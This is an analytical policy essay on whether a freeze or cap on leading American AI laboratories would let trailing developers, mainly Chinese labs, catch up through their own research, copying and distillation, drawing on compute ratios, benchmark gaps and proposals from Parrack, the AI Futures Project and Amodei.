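If governments had frozen the frontier in 2023, when GPT-4 was new, trailing developers would have had to do nearly all the later research with little help from AI and without the best-funded laboratories to lead it. The threefold yearly savings from better algorithms could easily have shrunk to much less. A freeze now would leave much more capable AI assistants available. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, if the answers are easy to check. They also found that the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. Finding a faster way to train a small model is an optimization task whose answer is easy to check.

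Anthropic or OpenAI could cut off customers who use their models for AI research, and a government could require it, but nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In danielms's judgment, today's open-weight models are not good enough for long stretches of AI research. A freeze today, combined with restrictions on the closed models, would therefore keep good research agents away from most trailing developers for a while.

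Trailing developers would still be working toward the level at which the leaders had stopped. If that level included the ability to do AI research, the first trailing developer to reach it could release the weights, and everyone further behind would get research agents as well. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year without such agents and ninefold with them, so that agents double the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale. A developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would catch up in 4.2 years without agents, and in 2.6 years if somebody released them after the first year. The speedup may be less than double, since Anthropic has far more compute for experiments than any trailing developer.

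If the leaders had stopped at a level where AI could help with research but not carry it out, catching up would not have given anyone agents that can carry out research. A trailing developer would first have had to pass the frontier using human researchers. Companies already hand whole research tasks to their agents, so a cap that held the leaders at their current level would be too late to stop trailing developers from getting such agents by catching up.

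## What trailing developers take from the leaders

Trailing developers have so far been able to read the leaders' papers, buy access to their models and hire their staff, so their past progress doesn't show how fast they would advance alone. A cap on the leaders would end only some of this help.

Epoch AI sees three ways for a laboratory with little compute to advance. It can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models, mostly by distilling them. Only the first can take it past the leaders, but the other two bring it close enough that a smaller discovery would put it ahead.

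Epoch AI doubts that these routes can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Its doubts apply to a race in which the leaders keep advancing, because a laboratory with less compute then has to innovate faster than its rivals to catch up. If the leaders stopped, that laboratory would only have to keep innovating.

### Original work

A freeze would not directly take anything away from a trailing developer's own research, and some of that research is good. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, scarce compute has led Chinese laboratories to focus their research on efficiency much more than American laboratories do. Moonshot AI, for example, built its Kimi-K2-Thinking model to work with 4-bit numbers, which makes it much cheaper to run. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes DeepSeek-R1's efficiency mainly to a change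 in reinforcement learning and describes Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as homegrown.

DeepSeek's R1 was a cheaper version of the reasoning models OpenAI had already shown to work. Trailing developers would need the same skill at reproducing proven advances to reach a frozen frontier. To go much further, one of them would have to be the first to make an advance as important as reasoning models.

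### Copying a method, and knowing that it works

Trailing developers can copy leaders without spying on them. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that people can learn a lot about a model by talking to it or reading the papers about it, and that companies hire their competitors' top researchers and question them about technical secrets.

Epoch AI's best-documented case is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. At first the public knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 percent on a standard set of proteins where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 operations, about half as many as AlphaFold 2 took. The university group with 150 chips could do that much computation in under seven hours. However, both teams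 could train on the same public archive of protein structures, whereas the leading AI laboratories keep most of their training data private.

Imitators moved just as fast after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Within months, several laboratories had their own reasoning models, some trained with several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek may have copied more than the idea, since OpenAI accused it of extracting o1's hidden reasoning and training on it.

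Epoch AI compares this rush to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched after Roger Bannister showed in 1954 that it was possible. Suppose a laboratory has ten research ideas, each costing $10 million to test, and only one works. If it tests them in random order, it will spend $55 million on average to find the right one, and it may well give up after five failures. If a rival has already succeeded, the laboratory knows that it will succeed too if it keeps testing. If the rival's product also reveals which idea worked, the cost falls to $10 million.

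A frozen leader would still show trailing developers what works up to its own level, but not beyond it. The leaders would stop producing new methods to copy immediately if they ended all research, and more gradually if the cap let them keep working on efficiency. Their existing unpublished methods could still spread, and could do so faster than before if their researchers left for firms outside the cap. Trailing developers would also keep copying one another.

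Epoch AI doubts that copying is enough to catch up, partly because the leaders normally gain ground during the perhaps three months an imitator needs for a training run, and partly because the leaders can copy the imitator's improvements in return. Neither reason would apply if a cap stopped the leaders from advancing.

### How distillation works

In its original sense, distillation means training a student model to match all of a teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives one word a 70 percent chance of coming next and another 20 percent, the student learns both numbers. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough for this, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects is a newsletter by Nathan Lambert, who has helped to build open models). Their customers see the text and have to train on that. For a model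 that fixes software, the process might go like this:

1. The developer collects tasks, such as thousands of broken programs with tests that show whether a repair works. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, calls collecting good tasks often the hardest part today.
2. It sends each task to the teacher and saves the answer, with the reasoning behind it if possible. Most companies hide the full reasoning, so some distillers ask the teacher to reconstruct it afterward.
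3. It runs the tests and discards the repairs that fail.
4. It trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, typically uses about a million tasks.
5. It gives the student new tasks to attempt by itself, and uses reinforcement learning to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

A teacher model can't do the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, for its student. A weak student makes mistakes that a strong teacher never makes, so it has to learn from its own attempts which of its habits lead to success. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, as Interconnects points out, and the student's developer has to pay for it. Interconnects lists the training stages of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5, and both models go through supervised fine-tuning first, then reinforcement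 learning on reasoning and agent tasks.

### How much compute it saves

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives the scores that Epoch AI reports on AIME (hard competition mathematics), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (PhD-level science).

| Model | Parameters active at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
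| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on the easier mathematics but loses nearly two-thirds of it on the harder test. Distillation therefore looks much more powerful on some benchmarks than on others. It reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only severalfold on GPQA. The training data was small, about 800,000 examples totaling 4 billion tokens.

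Epoch AI has only indirect evidence of how much distillation helps with broad ability. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, and distillation was one of several methods behind that result. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models it distilled them from. They do only slightly worse on many tests, but they recall fewer facts. Epoch AI concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the teacher's full range of abilities.

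That saving happens only once, whereas better methods bring gains every year. If distillation cuts the compute needed fivefold and other methods cut it threefold a year, distillation lets a developer catch up with a stopped frontier about a year and a half sooner, whether it has a hundredth of the leaders' compute (2.7 years instead of 4.2) or a ten-thousandth (6.9 years instead of 8.4).

Distillation helps only up to the teacher's level. If a student could never pass its teacher, the first developer would match the frontier after 2.7 years and then wait until its methods could reach the same level without a teacher, which happens at 4.2 years. Distillation would help it catch up sooner, but not overtake sooner.

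### Can a student pass a frozen teacher?

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, an essay whose author visited most of China's leading laboratories, argues that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher. It adds that the distilled model's developers can still end up ahead because they also improve it in other ways.

Distillation alone can make a student better than its teacher when a computer can check the answers. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 30 percent of the time. If the developer samples ten independent solutions to each problem, it will get at least one correct solution for about 97 percent of the problems. A student trained only on the correct solutions may learn to succeed more than 30 percent of the time. The benefit is smaller in practice, because the teacher fails some problems on every try. A student can also combine the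 strengths of several teachers.

Distilled models have outperformed the models they learned from. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than its larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. But Anthropic could use internal models and data that outsiders don't have.

Reinforcement learning offers a more general way past this obstacle. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills, argues that distillation mainly gives reinforcement learning a good start. The teacher's examples get a weak model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, and after that it improves mainly by learning from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed that even this start is optional by training one version of R1 with reinforcement learning and no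 examples of reasoning. That version learned to reason, though it was less efficient to train and behaved somewhat oddly.

A trailing developer can therefore surpass a frozen teacher in mathematics, programming and anything else a computer can check. In the example above, the developer might pass the frontier after 2.7 to 4.2 years, depending on how much reinforcement learning it can run. Surpassing the teacher is harder in work such as running a company, where success takes months to show and nobody can score ten thousand attempts.

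### What would be left to distill

A freeze would immediately end the supply of better teacher models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how MiniMax, in the middle of one distillation campaign, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Under a freeze, trailing developers could take as long as they liked to learn from the existing models.

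The leaders could cut off suspicious customers or keep their best models for their own products. But anyone with legitimate access can turn a model's answers into training data, so Fedasiuk considers a ban on distillation technically unenforceable. Open-weight teachers would remain available whatever the leaders did. Developers can also see these models' full probabilities, and Lambert suspects that they may be easier to distill from. He also says that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that builders of open reasoning models have had trouble replacing older teachers with stronger ones.

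Some caps could make distillation easier. As a stopgap, the AI Futures Project suggests a pause in which companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. That would stop the leaders from training, but it would also let distillers buy more of their models' output. The project's longer-term option would require companies to publish safety research, which trailing developers could also read.

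### The dispute over Chinese laboratories

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, although the United States has nine times China's AI compute, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). How much of China's success comes from American models became a political dispute in 2026.

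In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic wrote that the labs' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, according to Just Security. None of the three labs had publicly answered Anthropic when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

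The reported numbers then grew. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from a Washington think tank, adds 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba between April and June. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives a later figure for Alibaba of over 151 million exchanges between May and July. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House also said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire argues that distillers get a significant part of an enormously expensive training process at effectively no cost, and notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude.

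Lambert accepts that Chinese laboratories distill but thinks it matters less and less, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He attributes the "I'm Claude" answers to supervised fine-tuning on Claude's text, so they are evidence of distillation but not of how much it helped. Given the release dates, he thinks Fable 5 probably had no influence on Kimi K3. Moonshot could still have been collecting Fable's answers for a later model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

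The amount of text collected doesn't settle how much trailing developers gained from the leaders. Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, since the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 was about 20 billion. It dismisses DeepSeek's share as negligible. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as the other two developers', they contained 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, close to what the models trained on R1's outputs needed. But those models were learning to reason for the first time, while DeepSeek's could already reason.

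Critics also argue that Chinese laboratories could replace what they take from the leaders. American companies pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and the Zyphra author expects that China could do the same if it had to. Interconnected reports that China has no full-fledged industry for this yet and that one laboratory found local suppliers poor, but it considers the problem much easier than making advanced chips. It predicts a temporary setback, mainly for independent firms, because laboratories inside companies such as Alibaba can use their parents' data. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign, which counts against that distinction because Alibaba supposedly had less need of one.

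Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers also now base products on Chinese open models. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a circular route in which Chinese firms allegedly extract skills from closed American models and release open weights, which Western companies then train further. This matters for a cap because if even one developer successfully distills a leading model and releases the weights, everyone else can use the released model to train their own, including people whom the leaders have cut off.

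Both camps have interests at stake. Anthropic sells Claude and campaigns for export controls, while Zyphra distills and Lambert has used distillation in his work on open models. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. SCSP concedes that benchmark scores can't separate its effect from that of China's own engineering, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the official disclosures don't quantify it. Fedasiuk, who favors sanctions on laboratories that commit fraud, expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, since DeepSeek and others have shown they can do the later stages of training themselves.

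### The gap if the leaders slowed down

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that today's gap matters less for a cap than the gap that would exist if the leaders slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and an American-derived part. The American-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return from the United States, and research help from American models. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly matters a great deal and is comparatively easy to fix.

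A steady lag doesn't show how much of a trailing developer's progress comes from copying the leaders and how much from its own work. A laboratory that copied everything six months late would produce the same graph as one that advanced independently at the leaders' pace, six months behind. If the leaders stopped, the copier would stall at their level half a year later, while the independent laboratory would pass them.

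*America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing the American laboratories might slow everyone without a treaty. The essay presents this as speculation and calls for a measure of how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

The time a trailing developer would need to build a dangerous system after a freeze depends heavily on how much of its progress came from the leaders. Suppose trailing developers' methods improve threefold a year while the leaders are active, and a dangerous system would take ten times the effective compute of the frozen frontier. Once it had caught up with that frontier, a developer whose own compute stayed constant would need 2.1 years to build the system if all of its progress in methods came from its own work. If half of that progress (on a logarithmic scale) had come from the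 leaders and ended with the freeze, it would need 4.2 years, and if four-fifths had, it would need 10.5.

Some of the things on tilmanr and Schaeffer's list would continue under a freeze. Smugglers could still bring in chips, and researchers could still return to China, perhaps in greater numbers if American laboratories had less work for them. American models already on sale could still help with research. So even the part of Chinese progress that derives from the United States would not stop completely.

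The leaders' recent efforts to block distillation might partly test how much trailing developers depend on them. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) reports that no Chinese model now ranks in the top ten on Artificial Analysis's index. Qi thinks distillation probably helped China catch up, because each stronger American model was also a stronger teacher, and that American firms are now closing this route. But the index changed in October, and a Kimi model now outside the top ten ranked fourth under the old version. American laboratories have also sped up their own research, and the United States has tightened its chip controls. Nobody can yet say how much of any widening of the gap is due to reduced access to distillation.

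The AI Futures Project argues that slower leaders leave less to copy. This is sound, but it applies most strongly to the closest followers. A laboratory three months behind has already absorbed most of what the leaders have released, so a lack of new models and ideas would soon slow it down. A university group years behind would still have plenty to copy and might hardly notice the freeze for a long time. The closest followers are also the most likely to overtake first, so their dependence on the leaders matters most for a cap and is the most urgent to measure.

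## What happens if only American laboratories are capped

The followers most likely to overtake first are in China, and the largest of them could do so without a breakthrough. A university group may have a ten-thousandth of the leaders' compute, but Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If methods improve threefold a year and the Chinese laboratory gets no new chips, it would close that gap in 14 months, according to the overtaking formula. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would take between six and seven months.

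### The gap in late 2026

The most careful public measure of the gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale using their results on many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, k:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

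A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should score 50 percent. Epoch AI fits C, D and k to all the results at once, so hard and informative benchmarks count for more without anyone weighting them by hand.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For 2026, it reports an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. A reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, gives a more recent comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded six months earlier, on April 23.

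Other measures give different estimates, even for the same model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared Kimi K3 with American models in July on two indexes. K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, where agent tasks and short programming tasks make up 58 percent of the weight, and four to five months behind on the ECI.

| Measure | What it compares | Months behind |
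|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 with the nearest American models, July | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | American and Chinese trend lines, July | 2.9 |
| ECI | Kimi K3 with the nearest American models, July | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI | American and Chinese trend lines, July | 6.1 |
| ECI | Kimi K3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 Pro, October | 6 |
| ECI, forecast | Time for Chinese models to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 |

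Chinese laboratories do best on the kinds of task that count most in the Artificial Analysis index. K3 matched the best American models at writing fast code for chips, but it did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. None of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry.

British and American government institutes have tested one of those missing subjects, cyber capabilities. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results, including those from a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Moonshot had described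 K3 as comparable to the best American models. If a cap is meant to prevent dangerous capabilities, the cyber result is more relevant than a ranking based on everyday programming.

Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in performance rather than time. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. When the leaders already score near the top of a test, the last few percent can take many months of work.

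The last row of the table, unlike the others, measures what scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. The gap is usually measured by how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability, but the forward-looking gap is what matters under a freeze. The July forecasts for reaching Mythos Preview, which scaling01 put at 161 on the ECI, were too long. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed that score six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. But Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February 24, and counting from then, the lag was eight months. If a cap also froze unreleased models, the lag would be counted from the internal date, and trailing developers would have further to go.

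Six months is a reasonable estimate of China's lag behind the American frontier, give or take perhaps three months. Most informed guesses fall within this range. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the gap at about six months in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months when it released V4, and also quotes a security specialist's warning that China has models it doesn't release.

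### Parrack's case that America can afford to slow down

If American laboratories stopped today, that lead would probably be gone before the end of 2027. Parrack argues that it is the wrong thing to count on, and that the real American advantage is in compute, where the United States has about nine times as much as China and a lead of several years. Dan Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. Spending plans suggest that the advantage will last for a while. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in one year.

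More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and, as AI takes over more of the research, run more AI researchers. Research speed grows more slowly than compute, because some work has to wait for earlier results. Parrack therefore estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, if both sides have equally capable models. This is consistent with research speed growing with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.87).

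A leading American laboratory could therefore pace itself by matching its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and using the rest for safety, security and serving customers. It would also be pacing itself if it used twice its counterpart's research compute, which would make its research about 1.4 times as fast and widen its lead.

Parrack adds that pacing may not slow the laboratories much overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. Pacing would also give the laboratories time to protect their models. A lead is of little use if a foreign government can steal the models overnight, and he thinks the laboratories are not on track to prevent such a theft.

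Chinese laboratories have stayed roughly the same distance behind the frontier since 2023. If American research had been 1.9 times as fast and nothing else had mattered, the gap would very likely have widened. Copying and distillation probably explain part of the discrepancy. Parrack also expects the speed advantage to grow as AI does more of the research, so his figure of 1.9 may fit the next few years better than the last few.

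### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack considers three objections to his argument, one of which is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals, and that China has enough chips to match training runs that use about 100,000 chips, and possibly much larger runs.

Under Parrack's ratios, pooling China's compute could give a single Chinese project more than an American laboratory has, depending on the leading Chinese laboratory's share of the national total. If that share is a fifth, an American laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as the Chinese leader has 70 percent of China's total, so the pooled project could use more. If the share is 29 percent, the American laboratory and the pooled project would be equal. Pooling would have a serious drawback for China,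 however, since it would take chips away from other firms and their customers.

The United States as a whole would still have plenty of compute to respond with. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for other uses as China (8.5 units against 0.5). But that compute belongs to competing companies, and Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and will need government support.

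Another objection is that export controls might fail while America is going slowly. If the national advantage fell from ninefold to threefold and the gap between laboratories shrank in proportion, the leading American laboratory would have only about 1.2 times its counterpart's compute. It would then have almost no room to slow down.

The United States might also lose its lead by accident, because estimates of the gap can be wrong by several months and neither country sees all of the other's unreleased models. Parrack points out that even at equal capability, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy and, if necessary, in the military. This makes a narrow loss of the research lead less serious, though it would help little if a Chinese model were the first to improve itself without human help.

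All of this favors slowing down with the option to speed up again. A laboratory that slows down keeps its researchers, its experiments and its newest chips, and it can go faster if a rival gets close. A permanent stop would forbid the leaders from using Parrack's compute advantage, so that advantage would offer no protection. Researchers would leave, the most useful knowledge would go out of date, and Congress would have to repeal the law before anyone could respond.

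A pause of a few weeks avoids most of these problems. Abu Baker argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could start by coordinating among themselves, without waiting for China, because a one-month slowdown would not risk the American lead. The measured size of that lead supports this argument.

### How much slowing the domestic plans would involve

The AI Futures Project has proposed four options for the United States to adopt on its own. They are meant to come roughly in order of difficulty, but the government would choose only one of the middle two.

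- A temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally.
- Minimum shares of compute for serving outside customers (for example, 70 percent) and for published safety research (25 percent).
- A limit on the AI that companies may use for AI research, such as a ban on using any model that finished training less than nine months ago.
- A maximum level of risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which outside assessors would estimate for each company.

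The nine-month rule could give Chinese laboratories an unexpected advantage. If their models trail American ones by six months but have no waiting period, their research agents would at first be about three months ahead of those that American laboratories could use. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days avoids this problem because it is shorter than the six-month lead.

Larsen and Dean, two members of the project, later developed the compute option further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify each one by whether it helps to make models more capable, and publish totals that an independent auditor has checked. A cap would then limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities, which starts at 64 percent for their example company.

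The size of that share determines whether China catches up. Suppose a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart both start at 64 percent, the American one has 3.5 times the compute, and research speed follows the square-root rule. Suppose also that the American lead is six months, measured at the Chinese laboratory's pace, and that this pace stays constant.

| American share for capabilities | Research compute relative to the Chinese laboratory | Research speed relative to the Chinese laboratory | Time until the lead is gone |
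|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 3.5 | 1.9 | The lead grows |
| 18% | 1.0 | 1.0 | The lead stays the same |
| 15% | 0.82 | 0.91 | About 5 years |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.52 | About 1 year |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 6 months |

Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15 percent, close to the break-even point. The 70 and 25 percent minimums leave at most 5 percent, at which the lead lasts about a year. The calculation is sensitive to the starting ratio. If the American laboratory started with 2.5 times the compute instead of 3.5 times, the lead would last about two years under a 15 percent cap. The calculation also leaves out copying. If Chinese laboratories slowed down because American ones gave them less to copy, as the AI Futures Project expects, every lead in the table would last longer.

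### What publication would give to rivals

The AI Futures Project's plan would require companies to publish all the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. This is partly to stop companies from disguising capabilities research as safety research, which an auditor may find hard to detect. A company that did this would reveal its discoveries to every competitor.

The amount of published work could be very large. If an American laboratory has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, a quarter of that compute is almost as much as the counterpart's entire supply. Much of the work would benefit everyone, such as ways to detect deception or monitor agents. If Chinese laboratories adopted it, the first system to pass the frozen frontier might at least be safer.

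But some safety research also makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn text predictors into assistants, came partly from researchers working on safety. Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model might also help a rival train one more cheaply. Larsen and Dean reduce this problem by counting any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also helps with safety. Their definition leaves less in the safety category that rivals could use, but it puts a lot of real safety work under the cap.

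### Why the AI Futures Project wants a deal with China

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In the table above, the American lead lasts that long. But they think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

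Lifland, who also belongs to the AI Futures Project, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two, even with help from AI. The American lead is far shorter than the time he thinks researchers need, so he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary.

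He would begin with an American pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations would follow. If they failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. An American cap is therefore a temporary bargaining move in his plan.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any agreement that would leave it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. A pause that American negotiators could end is more useful in those negotiations than a law that binds American companies regardless of what China does.

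Parrack and Lifland agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks how much of it the United States can sustain. Lifland starts with how much pacing he thinks safety requires. If a year or two of extra safety work is enough, Parrack's approach could provide that time without a treaty. If the work takes ten years, the compute advantage would have to last all ten.

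### Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt

Amodei gives three reasons why stopping would be wrong: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are very large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind about safety. In September, he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). He therefore needs far less time than Lifland does and can hope to get it from the existing lead.

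He rejected earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Today's models do show such behavior, so he thinks slowing down to gain time is now worthwhile. By the same logic, a permanent freeze would eventually bring diminishing returns, because researchers would never see the problems that appear only in more capable systems.

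Bauschard's (2026) argument about authoritarian states in *The Race to What?* applies directly to a cap on American laboratories alone. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. The Cipher Brief similarly argues that armed forces need years to absorb new AI, so a lead of a few months means little to them.

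These objections are convincing for a lead of a few months between similar systems. They are weaker if the United States stops permanently, because the Chinese lead would keep growing. Neither Amodei nor Lifland supports a permanent stop by the United States alone. They disagree about whether to pause first and seek an agreement or to keep going more slowly.

### Chips over the next five to ten years

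Over a longer period, the result depends partly on how many advanced chips China can buy or make. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Nvidia's H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, China's best AI chip. Huawei's plans show slower improvement than Nvidia's. The US government was reportedly planning to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best, which could be better than anything Chinese companies make.

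Experts disagree about whether restrictions work. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that people overstate the speed and quality of China's replacements for American chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail, partly because of smuggling. Congress is considering stronger measures, including a Chip Security Act that would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorized locations.

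RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a more hopeful argument for controls. It argues that China can still concentrate enough chips on a few important projects, but that a shortage may hurt it more later because frontier training runs keep growing. CSIS expects that by 2030 a single frontier model could need millions of chips. Both arguments assume that frontier runs will keep getting larger. If American laboratories stopped scaling up, the run that a Chinese laboratory had to match would stop growing.

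Controls could still affect how far China went after passing the frozen frontier. The table starts from a 3.5-fold gap and assumes that Chinese laboratories' methods improve threefold a year until they draw level. It then shows how much longer they would need to reach 100 times the frozen frontier's effective compute if that rate continued, or if it fell to 1.7-fold a year (half as fast on a logarithmic scale) because they had nobody left to copy.

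| Yearly growth in the Chinese laboratory's compute | Years to draw level | Further years at 3-fold | Further years at 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 1.5 times | 0.8 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 2 times | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

Even if controls stopped all growth in Chinese compute, Chinese laboratories would overtake American ones only a few months later than they otherwise would. The controls could lengthen the later stage by several years, mainly if Chinese laboratories made slow progress on their own. But perfect controls are unlikely, because Chinese factories already make AI chips and would gain the most from a shortage.

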